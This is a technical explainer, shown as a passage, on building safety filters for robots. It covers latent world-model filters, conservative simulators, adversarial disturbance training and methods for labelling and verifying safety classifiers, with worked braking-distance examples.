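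Nakamura and colleagues tested their filter on a real robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. They trained one controller on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it learned a grip that spills sweets from an open one. The filter reduced this controller's number of spills by 63.6%, but it still spilled sweets in about a quarter of the runs. They note that even a perfect solution would give assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. For instance, when a world model for a car was trained without any right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right.

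### Information missing from the images

A latent safety filter depends on the images containing the information that determines safety. Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways this can fail. In an estimation gap, the observation doesn't show whether a failure is happening now, as with the hot wax. In a prediction gap, the failure is visible once it happens, but earlier observations don't show that it is coming.

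One example of a prediction gap is a robot that tilts an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice. The camera can detect spilled rice but not rice inside the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model estimated the probability of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once. Half of the training runs used an empty bottle, so a low estimate may be a reasonable average over both cases, but it is a poor basis for safety decisions. Under the cautious rule, the bottle counts as full until a sensor shows that it is empty.

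A classifier's accuracy can hide such gaps. In the wax task, a simple classifier on the camera's latents had an accuracy of 87%, which sounds good. But most examples were safe, and its average accuracy over the two classes was only 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring how much the observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y. Their measure is

I(Y;X) / H(Y), where I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

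H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the observation, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The result is 0 if the observation gives no information about safety and 1 if it determines the label. The estimates were 0.22 for the colour camera and 0.80 for the infrared camera. For the rice, the colour camera scored 0.96, because the measure covers only whether rice has already spilled. A high score therefore doesn't rule out a prediction gap, so designers have to test predictions of future failures separately.

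A sensor that is too expensive or fragile for everyday use can still help during training. Kim and colleagues used infrared images to train a world model that later received only colour images. This improved safety but also made the robot more cautious. Training with infrared images can't help the model recover a temperature that has no effect on the colour images, but it encourages the encoder to keep any information about temperature that the colour images contain.

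### Information lost by the encoder

An encoder can also discard information that the image contains. World models usually learn to predict what happens next, and an encoder can do this well without keeping everything that matters for safety. If a safe and an unsafe state have the same latent, every classifier that uses the latent must give them the same label, so a cautious filter will reject both.

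*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions a filter rejects in this way. In the simulated task, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with one block in a random position. Each encoder receives two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images show where the block is. An action consists of five pushes, and if the filter rejects it, the ball brakes instead. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. In 3,000 episodes of random actions, 16.8% of the recorded actions were hazards.

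To compare encoders, Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells. If a cell contains eight safe actions and two hazards, a filter that makes one decision per cell can stop the hazards only by rejecting the safe actions too. They call the share of all safe actions that lie in such mixed cells the overlap, and prove that it is the smallest share of safe actions such a filter can reject while accepting no hazard in the data.

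They measured the overlap for three encoders: one from an ordinary world model, one from a world model that also learned to predict the safety labels, and a separate one that learned only from those labels. They then trained the same type of classifier on each latent and set its threshold to accept about 2% of hazards. This classifier can make different decisions within a cell, so it can reject fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

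| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions rejected | Hazards caused by the block and accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall or the block. With the separate safety encoder, the collision rate fell to 7%. The other two filters allowed fewer collisions, mainly because they stopped the ball so often.

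Mootz and colleagues also created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model gave both scenes the same label in every pair. Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised the share of correctly separated pairs to only 10%, compared with 86% for the separate encoder. The ordinary filter had still met its target of accepting about 2% of all hazards, because most hazards involved walls. A classifier can therefore have a low overall error rate and still be unable to detect a particular danger.

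The overlap depends on cell size, so it is more useful for comparing encoders than as an absolute measure of caution. With twice as many latent cells, it fell to 84–86% for the ordinary world model and 37% for the separate encoder. The number of safe actions the classifier rejects evidently depends on the form of its input as well as on missing information. When it received the exact positions of the ball and the block, it still rejected 25.9% of the safe actions, more than with the separate encoder's latent. All these results come from one simulated maze and one world model, so the advantage of a separate encoder may be smaller elsewhere.

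### Unfamiliar observations

A classifier can give the wrong output for an observation that contains all the necessary information if that observation is unlike the training data. Training adjusts the classifier's output on the examples, but nothing ensures a sensible output far from them. Suppose engineers train a classifier for the braking robot only at speeds between 2 and 4 m/s. The true stopping distances are 0.5 metres at 2 m/s and 2 metres at 4 m/s, and a straight line between these points works well in that range. Extended to 12 m/s, the line gives 8 metres, but the robot would need 18. If the robot were 15 metres from the wall at that speed, the classifier would confidently output "safe" because the robot would be 7 metres on the safe side of the classifier's boundary.

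World models can make unfamiliar situations harder to notice. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained one on data in which a simulated car never entered a forbidden area. When they used it to predict a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place common in the data. The predicted latent looked familiar, so checking it alone would have missed the error. They therefore check whether the step from one latent to the next is familiar.

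They train several networks to predict the next latent, each from a different random starting point. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of data and disagree where they had little. But disagreement must be distinguished from real randomness in the environment. If every network predicts that a coin will land heads half the time, the outcome is uncertain but the networks agree. If half of them are sure of heads and the other half are sure of tails, they lack knowledge. Seo and colleagues separate the two with

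u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H measures how spread out a prediction is. In the first case u is zero, and in the second it is large. They set a threshold ε using familiar data that they kept out of training, so that ordinary steps rarely exceed it (a form of statistical calibration).

An alarm alone would not help a robot that is already in an unfamiliar situation, because its predictions for every escape route may be wrong too. Seo and colleagues therefore treat unfamiliar steps as failures and include them in the margin used by the safety Bellman equation:

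new margin = min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here l(z) is the original margin for the latent z, and κ is a positive scaling factor. The new margin is negative if the latent represents a known failure or if u exceeds the threshold. The filter then learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them, as it does with known failures.

In one test, the training data consisted of 1,000 safe drives and no failures. The filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states and accepted 93% of the safe ones. A version that checked only whether the latent looked familiar recognised 56% of the unsafe states. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the share of unsafe states recognised fell from 95% to 43%.

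In another simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with the filter that avoided unfamiliar steps. That filter intervened in 37.7% of steps, compared with 7.2% for the ordinary one, and the share of runs that ended without success or failure rose from 1% to 8%. Rejecting unfamiliar steps is another form of caution, and it also produces false-unsafe errors.

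The world model can still predict a familiar step wrongly, and networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear during operation. A dirty lens or strong glare would break the second assumption, and the difference between simulated and real camera images could also break it.

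## What makes a simulator conservative, and how is one built?

A simulator is conservative if it allows every outcome that the real system can produce. Let R(s, a) be the set of states that can really follow action a in state s, and let S(s, a) be the set that can follow it in the simulator. The requirement is

R(s, a) ⊆ S(s, a) for every state s and every action a

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Engineers can meet this condition without knowing how likely each outcome is, and S(s, a) may include outcomes that never occur in reality.

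### Why safety carries over to reality

Take a set W of states in which an agent can stay forever in the simulator. W contains no failure states, and in each of its states the agent has some action a for which S(s, a) ⊆ W. By containment,

R(s, a) ⊆ S(s, a) ⊆ W

so the same action keeps the real system in W too. The next state is again in W, where the same argument applies, so the agent can avoid failure forever in reality. The largest possible W is the winning region from the safety game. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, call it the maximal robust controlled-invariant set.

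Every state or action that is safe in the simulator is therefore safe in reality, but the reverse need not hold. At the extreme, a simulator in which any action could lead to any state would satisfy the definition, but it would have no safe states.

The proof works only if the simulator has the same failure states as reality. If the designers list the walls but forget a glass door, W can include states in which the robot drives through the door. Adding more outcomes to the simulator will not remove those states from W.

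The state must also include everything relevant to safety. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) models a car brake that responds to a command only after 0.14 seconds. With that delay, the braking robot would travel another 0.84 metres at 6 m/s before slowing down, so it would need 5.34 metres to stop instead of 4.5. A simulator whose state consists only of speed and distance can't represent a command that has not yet taken effect. The state in the car brake model includes the pressures from the last nine time steps. A simulator could instead keep the smaller state and allow the brakes to fail to respond at any given step. This satisfies containment, but it also allows brakes that never respond, so no robot moving towards a wall would be safe in the simulator.

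Finally, containment has to hold throughout W, because a learning agent may try any safe action in any part of it. The proof doesn't use containment outside W, so the simulator can be wrong about what happens after a crash. If the engineers have tested the robot only up to 4 m/s, they have no measurements to support containment at 6 m/s. They can count speeds above 4 m/s as failures, much as Seo and colleagues did with unfamiliar steps, so that W excludes those speeds.

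Containment is enough only for the worst-case definition of safety. Suppose the wind pushes the drone off course 20% of the time in reality but only 5% of the time in the simulator. The simulator contains every real outcome, but the calculated risk of flying north from cell 4A is 5% when the real risk is 20%. Designers who use a risk limit also have to ensure the simulator doesn't underestimate the probability of harm.

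### The price of caution

The robot's real brakes decelerate it at b = 4 m/s², so it needs 4.5 metres to stop from 6 m/s. If the designers assume b = 3, the simulated robot needs 6 metres. At that speed, states between 4.5 and 6 metres from the wall are safe in reality but unsafe in the simulator, so the agent cannot use this 1.5-metre band. The band grows with the square of the speed, from 17 centimetres at 2 m/s to 6 metres at 12 m/s. At 10 metres from the wall, the robot may drive no faster than 7.7 m/s, although it could still stop from 8.9 m/s.

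If the designers assume b = 5, the simulated robot needs only 3.6 metres to stop. A robot 4 metres from the wall at 6 m/s then counts as safe, but the real robot will hit the wall at 2 m/s even under full braking. The first assumption is also wrong by 1 m/s², but that error makes the robot slower instead of causing a crash.

### No single value is worst everywhere

A simulator with b fixed at 3 does not satisfy the definition. After 0.1 seconds of full braking from 6 m/s, the simulated robot moves at 5.7 m/s and the real one at 5.6 m/s, so the simulator does not include the real outcome. The labels are still cautious because the real robot's brakes are stronger, which can only help when it is approaching a wall.

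Stronger brakes can cause a collision when another vehicle is close behind. Suppose a second vehicle follows 1 metre behind the robot, also at 6 m/s. Both start braking at the same moment, and the second vehicle slows at 3 m/s², so it needs 6 metres to stop. The simulated robot also needs 6 metres, so the gap stays at 1 metre and they don't collide. The real robot stops after 4.5 metres, which leaves the second vehicle only 5.5 metres, and it runs into the robot.

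A conservative simulator therefore has to allow a range of values, such as every b from 3 to 5, and count an action as safe only if it is safe for all of them. The worst value is 3 when the wall is ahead and 5 when a vehicle is close behind.

Designers must also decide how often b can change. If b can change at every step, the simulator covers floors with wet patches as well as brakes whose strength is constant but unknown. If b stays the same throughout a run, it becomes an unknown part of the state. An agent can then test its brakes briefly at a safe distance and use what it learns, which would be pointless if b could change a moment later. Allowing b to change at every step is more cautious and is the better choice if nobody knows whether the brakes are consistent.

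### Fitting the limits to measurements

Designers can choose the limits from experience or fit them to measurements of the real system. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) treats the fitting as an optimisation problem for robots, where the goal is to make the model's predicted sets as small as possible while still containing every measured output. Control engineers call a model conformant if it covers the real system's behaviour.

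There are several degrees of conformance. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, compare three:

- Reachset conformance, the weakest, requires each real output to lie in the set of outputs that the model can reach at that time.
- Trace conformance requires the model to be able to reproduce each whole sequence of outputs.
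- Simulation conformance, the strictest, requires the model to reproduce the states as well. Engineers can check it one step at a time, but they have to measure the full state.

Simulation conformance is closest to the containment condition. Reachset conformance, the weakest version, may not be enough. For example, a disturbance pushes a resting pendulum to the left or right, and at the next measurement it is still on the same side. A model in which the pendulum switches sides between the two measurements would still satisfy reachset conformance for runs that start from rest, because both sides are possible at each measurement. But the model would be wrong about every run. An agent that saw the pendulum on the left and trusted this model would expect the left side to be clear a moment later. Reachset conformance is enough to check a fixed sequence of actions from a known start, but not to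 produce a safety label, which has to describe what can happen next from the current state.

Reachset conformance is easier to establish, and the study of the car brake uses it. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues build their model in three steps:

1. Start with an ordinary model that predicts a single outcome.
2. Add unknown terms where the model may be wrong, such as in the pressure or the friction.
3. Find limits for these terms that keep the predicted sets as small as possible while enclosing every measurement.

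They recorded eight stops from 100 km/h, with hot, cold, wet and corroded brakes. An ordinary model fitted to six of these runs together had a mean squared pressure error about ten times that of models fitted to each run separately. When they instead fitted limits to the same six runs, the predicted sets contained all the measurements, including those from the two runs left out.

Two extra runs are weak evidence, and the formal guarantee is weaker still. The expected probability that a new run stays within the predicted sets is at least

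1 − p/(n + 1)

where p is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of runs. With six limits and six runs, this is one in seven, or about 14%. A guarantee of 99% would require 599 runs. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues themselves warn that eight runs are enough only to demonstrate the method. The guarantee also applies only if the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same mixture of conditions. All eight runs used the same commanded pressure, so the guarantee does not extend to gentler braking.

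A small change to the system can also invalidate the limits. When the engineers doubled one setting of the pressure controller, the measured pressure left the predicted sets between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the run, and they had to widen the limits. If the changed system hasn't been measured yet, they recommend adding a margin based on engineering judgement, which carries no statistical guarantee.

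Engineers don't always have to test a large system as a whole. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove that connecting models fitted to separate parts produces a model that still covers the combined system. They modeled the brake's hydraulics and friction separately, then connected the two models. The combined model predicted larger sets than a model fitted to the whole brake, because each part's model has to allow for the other part's worst-case behavior.

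More data can make containment more plausible but can't prove it. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that nobody can obtain the full set of a real system's outputs, so measurements have to be used instead. If the measurements are noisy, the guarantees apply to the measured values and may not hold for the true state.

### Bounding the gap between two models

A range for the brakes covers only errors that the brakes can cause. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, instead bound the error in the predicted state, whatever its cause. Let f(s, a) be the next state predicted by a simple model and f̂(s, a) the one predicted by a detailed simulator. For each state variable, they look for a function g such that

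|f̂(s, a) − f(s, a)| ≤ g(s, a)

The conservative simulator then allows every next state between f(s, a) − g(s, a) and f(s, a) + g(s, a).

Because g depends on the state and action, the simulator needs to be cautious only where the simple model is poor. Suppose the floor is wet in the last 2 metres before the wall, so the brakes slow the robot by only 3 m/s² there. If the designers assume b = 3 everywhere, the robot needs 6 metres to stop from 6 m/s. If they assume it only for the wet part, the robot needs 5 metres. It slows to about 3.5 m/s over the first 3 metres and then stops within the 2 wet metres.

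Sangeerth and Jagtap represent g by a neural network. They run both models from a dense grid of states and actions and train the network until g is at least as large as the gap at every sampled point. To cover the points between the samples, they add a margin:

margin = L₁√(εₓ² + εᵤ²) + L₂ₓεₓ + L₂ᵤεᵤ

Here εₓ is the largest possible distance from a state to the nearest sampled state, and εᵤ is the largest possible distance from an action to the nearest sampled action. L₁ limits how quickly g can change, and L₂ₓ and L₂ᵤ limit how quickly the actual gap can change with the state and the action, respectively.

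The margin can be larger than the gap. In one of their tests, on a wheeled robot with two position coordinates, the fitted gap was at most 0.11 in one direction and 0.08 in the other. With L₁ = 10, εₓ = 0.01 and εᵤ = 0.014, the margin is about 0.20, nearly all of it from the first term. The simulator therefore has to allow an error of up to about 0.31 either way in the first direction, although the robot can move at most 0.3 in one step. Denser samples would reduce the margin, but collecting the data and training the network already took about a day and a half for this very simple system.

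The bound also covers only the gap between the simple model and Gazebo, the detailed simulator. If Gazebo differs from the real robot, designers need a second bound for that difference. The margin assumes that the gap changes gradually, which is doubtful when objects touch, because a robot that just clips an obstacle can end up in a very different state from one that just misses it.

### Training an adversary

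After deciding which outcomes to allow, the designers have to find the worst one. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible, because ten uncertain quantities with three values each give 59,049 combinations at every step.

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, search for the worst case with a trained adversary. One policy controls the robot and learns to keep it safe, while a second policy chooses disturbances within the allowed range and learns to make the robot fail. A third network, the critic, learns the safety value. Training repeats three steps, which Hsu and colleagues set out as follows:

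1. The two policies play safety games against each other in simulation, which produces a record of states and actions.
2. All three networks learn from this record, using the safety Bellman equation with a worst-case disturbance.
3. Earlier and later versions of the policies play each other, and a leaderboard ranks them.

The adversary can use only the disturbances that the designers allow, so it can't correct for a range that is too narrow. The adversary may also be too weak. If it never learns to combine a gust with a slippery floor, the learned safety value will be too high in states where that combination leads to failure, and the labels taken from the training won't be conservative even though the simulator is.

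Later work has tried to make the training more reliable. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that its version of the training converges to an equilibrium between the two policies, but only locally, so a very different disturbance might still do more harm. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines a safety value for every combination of state, action and disturbance, which can be used to rate a proposed action against a particular disturbance.

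The disturbance can also be another agent. Wu and colleagues used MAGICS for a game in which two four-legged robots race for each other's line on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. During safety training, an adversary controls the opponent and tries to cause one of these failures, so the designers don't have to guess how a real opponent will play. Wu and colleagues then trained the robots to win with the resulting safety filter in place. In simulation, these robots won more often than robots trained with eight other safe-learning methods, so preparing for a worst-case opponent evidently did not make them too cautious to compete.

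### Disturbances in a learned model

If the simulator is a world model, designers can't set a range for wind or friction, because its latents don't represent these quantities separately. Seo and Bajcsy instead let the adversary change the predicted next latent. The changed prediction has to stay close to the original in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The resulting latent also has to look familiar. They set both limits using 1,000 recorded drives kept out of training, so that each limit should hold throughout at least 99% of similar drives.

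The results depend heavily on these limits. For a simulated car that a disturbance pushes off its path, Seo and Bajcsy report:

| Limits on the adversary | Unsafe states missed | Safe states rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits as calibrated | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Closeness limit halved | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Closeness limit doubled | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| No familiarity limit | 0.0% | 75.9% |

If the limit were doubled or the familiarity check removed, the adversary could exploit predicted motion that no real car would produce. Such a filter misses almost no unsafe states, but it rejects about three quarters of the safe ones.

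A simpler approach is to draw ten random predictions from the world model and use the worst. For the car, this missed only 1.7% of the unsafe states but rejected 16.2% of the safe ones. The approach was much less useful in a harder simulated task, where a robot arm tilted one block to slide a second block onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied, and the robot could not observe them. One controller failed in 54% of runs without a filter, 50% with the worst of ten predictions and 19% with the trained adversary. There are many more ways for a block to slide than for a car to drift, so ten random predictions are less likely to include the worst one.

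Seo and Bajcsy also tested the adversarial filter on a real robot arm that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. They covered the spatula with different kinds of tape to vary the friction. The filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. However, the world model learns about disturbances only from its training data, so the adversary can't reliably imitate kinds of disturbance missing from that data.

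### Why ordinary domain randomisation is not conservative

Domain randomisation also varies the simulator's parameters but usually averages the results. Suppose b is 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability, and the robot is 5 metres from the wall at 6 m/s. It needs 6, 4.5 or 3.6 metres to stop. It stops in time in two of the three versions, so a majority vote would label the state "safe". The average safety value is also positive, at 5 − 4.7 = 0.3. But if the real brakes have b = 3, the robot will hit the wall at about 2.4 m/s.

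A cautious label would use the lowest of the three safety values, which is −1. This works if the versions include the worst case, but random versions often don't. Suppose b can be anywhere from 3 to 5, and the robot is 5.9 metres from the wall. Only values below about 3.05 cause a collision, and they make up 2.5% of the range, so ten random versions would miss all of them 77% of the time. With several uncertain parameters, a bad combination is even less likely to be sampled.

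### SPiDR's penalty for disagreement

*SPiDR* bases its penalty on a bound on a policy's real cost, where cost is a number that measures harm:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + average of [γL/(1 − γ)] · D(s, a)

D(s, a) measures how far the simulated next states are from the real ones, and L limits how much a change of state can change the future cost. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later costs. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, which is large because a small error can recur at every step of a long run. A policy can therefore stay within its cost budget in simulation and exceed it in reality.

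Nobody can calculate D without data from the real system, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between versions of the simulator as a substitute. At each step, it simulates the same action in several versions and adds up the variances of the predicted state variables. This sum, v(s, a), increases the cost used in training:

new cost = c(s, a) + λv(s, a)

where c is the original cost and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the braking robot at 6 m/s, 0.1 seconds of full braking leads to 5.7, 5.6 or 5.5 m/s, so v is positive. If the robot keeps its speed, all three versions agree and v is zero. The penalty therefore falls on braking and not on driving towards the wall, which only the original cost of a collision discourages. Over a whole run, the two costs together favour a slow approach, because the robot then needs less hard braking.

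SPiDR trained policies entirely in simulation and then tested them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. Its policies stayed within the safety budget on both machines, while policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but exceeded it on both machines. On the race car, SPiDR also performed the task better, because it drove more slowly and overshot the target less often. On the four-legged robot, SPiDR completed every trial without a fall, while the competing method RAMU followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. RAMU used its default settings, though, and might do better with tuning. Each policy had only five trials on the car and ten on the four-legged robot, so rare failures could easily have gone unnoticed.

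SPiDR's theorem guarantees that a policy will stay within its real budget if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the true gap. Basing the penalty on disagreement does not ensure that it is this large, because all the simulated versions may have the same error. Suppose the real floor slopes down towards the wall but is level in every version. All versions then predict that a coasting robot keeps its speed, while the real robot speeds up. The disagreement is zero, so the penalty is zero for every value of λ. The assumption that the penalty is large enough is more plausible if the real system closely resembles some of the simulated versions.

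SPiDR trains policies rather than classifiers. Its guarantee limits the expected total cost of one policy, and a cost budget above zero allows some harm. The guarantee does not identify which individual states and actions are safe, so a shield could not use it directly to check another agent's actions.

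## How are simulator runs turned into labels and a trained classifier?

With a conservative simulator, engineers can train a safety classifier in six steps:

1. Sample states and actions, including states that the agent should never reach.
2. Start the simulator in each state, apply the action and continue the run under the disturbances that the simulator allows.
3. Label the action "safe" or "unsafe" according to the outcome.
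4. Train a network to predict the label from the state and action, or from simulated sensor readings and the action.
5. Choose the score above which the classifier outputs "safe", using examples kept out of training.
6. Test the classifier on new simulator runs.

No published method seems to combine all six steps with a simulator built to overestimate danger, so the full procedure is an inference from work on individual steps. ISAACS probably comes closest. Its critic learns a safety value against an adversary, and applying a threshold to that value would give a classifier. *C-STEP* (2026) needs the simulator to report only whether a run ended early. It assesses a state by the size of the region the agent can still reach from it, but its theory assumes that each action has only one outcome.

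### Four ways to label an action

Suppose the braking robot is 6.5 metres from the wall and moving at 6 m/s, and the proposed action is to keep that speed for 0.1 seconds. The simulator allows any braking strength from 3 to 5 m/s². After the action, the robot will be 5.9 metres from the wall and may need 6 metres to stop, so the correct label in this simulator is "unsafe".

The simplest method labels an action "unsafe" if harm occurs within k steps. The label depends on what the robot does after the action. If the robot never brakes, it hits the wall during the eleventh step, so a ten-step check labels the action "safe". A 20-step check detects the collision, but it also labels the action "unsafe" at 11 metres, where the robot could easily stop. If the robot brakes fully at the weakest strength, it doesn't collide until the nineteenth step. The check therefore has to simulate the robot braking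 and last as long as the robot needs to stop.

In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) measured the effect of short runs using a simulated underwater vehicle. When the labels came from 0.8-second runs, which were too short for the vehicle to brake, 3.9% of the states that the trained network classified as safe led to failure. With 2-second runs, this fell to 0.6%.

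Alternatively, the simulator can switch to a fallback policy after the action. It labels the action "safe" only if the fallback avoids failure under every disturbance until the system reaches a state in which it can stay, such as a standstill. Suppose the fallback uses only half the braking force. The robot might then slow at 1.5 m/s² and need 12 metres to stop, so the action would be labelled "unsafe" at 10 metres even though full braking would work. A successful fallback shows that failure can be avoided, so the method errs only on the side of caution, by labelling some actions "unsafe" when a better fallback would have succeeded.

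Engineers can reduce these false-unsafe errors by trying many sequences of actions and keeping the best. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026), in *VertexCBF*, try only extreme actions, such as full braking or full acceleration. They consider systems in which the rate of change of the state depends linearly on the action, and for these an extreme action is almost always among the best. With two extreme actions and 40 steps, there are still about a trillion sequences, so their program keeps only the most promising ones at each step. The label is a number:

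y(s) = max over the sequences tried of min over the steps of l(state)

Here l is the margin from the safety Bellman equation, and it is negative in failure states. If the search misses the best sequence, the label can only be too low, which is again the cautious direction. Runs that are too short can make the label too high.

These labels come from a model without disturbances. In a conservative simulator, the program also has to search for the worst disturbance. Engineers can save computing time by checking only some of the agent's options, since this can only make a state look less safe. Checking only some of the disturbances, such as wind, may cause false-safe errors because it can only make a state look safer.

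If a verified safe set is available, one short simulation per action is enough to label it. In *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024) hold each sampled action for a short time Δt, then label it +1 if the system is still inside the safe set and −1 if it has left. A longer Δt adds a margin near the edge of the set but may leave the agent with no acceptable action.

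The third labelling method, backward computation on a grid, can produce such a set. It labels all grid points together and accounts for every combination of action and disturbance on the grid, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For a robot model with five variables, Derajić used only seven grid points along each heading and speed axis. A network is still useful once the grid labels exist, because it can learn to reproduce them from sensor readings.

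The fourth method uses reinforcement learning to learn a safety value, based on the safety Bellman equation with an adversarial disturbance, and labels each state by the value's sign. It can handle more variables than a grid can, but it can overestimate or underestimate safety. *Contract2Reach* (2026) reports an extreme overestimate from a related method, which trains a network directly to satisfy the continuous-time form of the equation. On one test system, that network classified nearly every state as safe.

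If engineers can run the simulator but not analyse it mathematically, fallback labels seem the best choice. They need only ordinary runs, and a weak fallback causes only false-unsafe errors. The remaining difficulty is checking the fallback against every disturbance.

### Why "safe" is harder to label than "unsafe"

For a given fallback, one failed run is enough to label an action "unsafe", but no number of successful runs proves it safe, because the next disturbance might cause a failure.

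*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* avoids the problem by doing without "safe" examples. It trains a classifier F to distinguish state-action pairs recorded in runs that ended in failure from pairs drawn from all runs. Let y = 1 mean that a run ends in failure. The ideal classifier is

F(s, a) = p(s, a | y = 1) p(y = 1) / [p(s, a | y = 1) p(y = 1) + p(s, a)]

and the risk follows from its output:

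p(y = 1 | s, a) = F(s, a) / (1 − F(s, a))

Suppose one run in five ends in failure, and a certain state-action pair makes up 2% of the steps in the failed runs and 0.5% of the steps in all runs. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.02 gives 0.004, so F is 0.004/(0.004 + 0.005), or about 0.44, and the risk is 0.004/0.005, or 80%.

This risk depends on the policy that produced the runs. If that policy often drives into walls, even a harmless action far from a wall will have a high risk. The method also assumes that risk rises linearly during a failed run. Suppose a robot drives at 6 m/s for 100 steps of 0.1 seconds and then hits a wall. If the risk starts at 10% and the limit is 50%, the unsafe region begins at step 44 under this assumption, when the robot is still about 34 metres from the wall and could stop in 4.5 metres. Labels from a fallback policy would put the boundary much closer to the wall.

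### What successful runs can establish

If an action leads to failure with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. So if 300 runs produce no failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n runs without a failure is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 runs.

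Every label requires its own simulator runs. If 10,000 sampled actions each have a 1% failure rate, about 490 will get through 300 runs without failing and be labelled "safe". *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* tests a whole region of states instead of a single action.

This 2026 paper looks for the part of a learned safe set in which the failure rate is at most 1%, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. Reaching that confidence takes about 2,300 successful runs from random states in the region. This takes far less computation than testing every action, but the result is an average over the region, which could still contain a small group of very dangerous states.

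The limit also holds only when disturbances are drawn the same way as in the test. Suppose the robot is 5.5 metres from the wall and moving at 6 m/s, and the simulator draws a new braking strength between 3 and 5 m/s² at each step. Weak and strong steps mostly cancel out, so fewer than one run in 100,000 ends in a collision. If the brakes stay at 3 m/s², which the simulator allows but random draws almost never produce, the robot needs 6 metres to stop and always hits the wall.

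*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) describes a similar case. A network trained to steer a simulated zeppelin in uniformly random wind flew for 30,000 steps without a crash. Verification then proved that the network was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely winds could make it crash. Even if the 30,000 steps had been independent, they would only have been evidence that the failure rate was below about one in 10,000 per step, and only for winds drawn in the same way.

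Teuber and colleagues start their verification from a set of permitted actions that a theorem prover has shown to be safe for unlimited time. A second program then checks whether the network chooses a permitted action for every possible input, and lists the input regions where it does not. They also applied this method to networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft in level flight. The networks were safe after two of the eight previous advisories tested and unsafe after the other six. In one example, a network advised the pilot to climb and then to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

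One could verify a safety classifier in the same way, by checking that it never outputs "safe" for an action outside the permitted set. But the method requires a mathematical model of the system, and the largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified had only 270 units. The method also treats extremely unlikely failures the same as likely ones. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) addresses this by dividing the inputs into small cells, finding every action the network might choose in each cell and calculating the probability of failure from that cell. All-or-nothing verification is appropriate for a conservative simulator without known probabilities.

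### How fitting a network brings false-safe errors back

If the labelling covers every disturbance in a conservative simulator, only the "unsafe" labels can be wrong in reality. A network trained on these labels can also be wrong when it predicts "safe", because it has to draw a boundary between the examples and may put some of them on the wrong side.

In the earlier braking example, the real brakes slow the robot at 4 m/s² and the simulator assumes 3 m/s². At 6 m/s, the simulated stopping distance is 1.5 metres longer than the real one, so if the network places the boundary 0.3 metres too close to the wall, the robot still has a margin of 1.2 metres. At 2 m/s, the margin is only 17 centimetres before any error, and the same error puts the boundary where the robot can no longer stop in time. A conservative simulator protects against a fitting error only where the margin is larger than the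 error, which here means above about 2.7 m/s.

The form of the network can rule out some false-safe errors completely. Derajić and colleagues compute the safety value as

V(s) = l(s) − r(s), with r(s) ≥ 0

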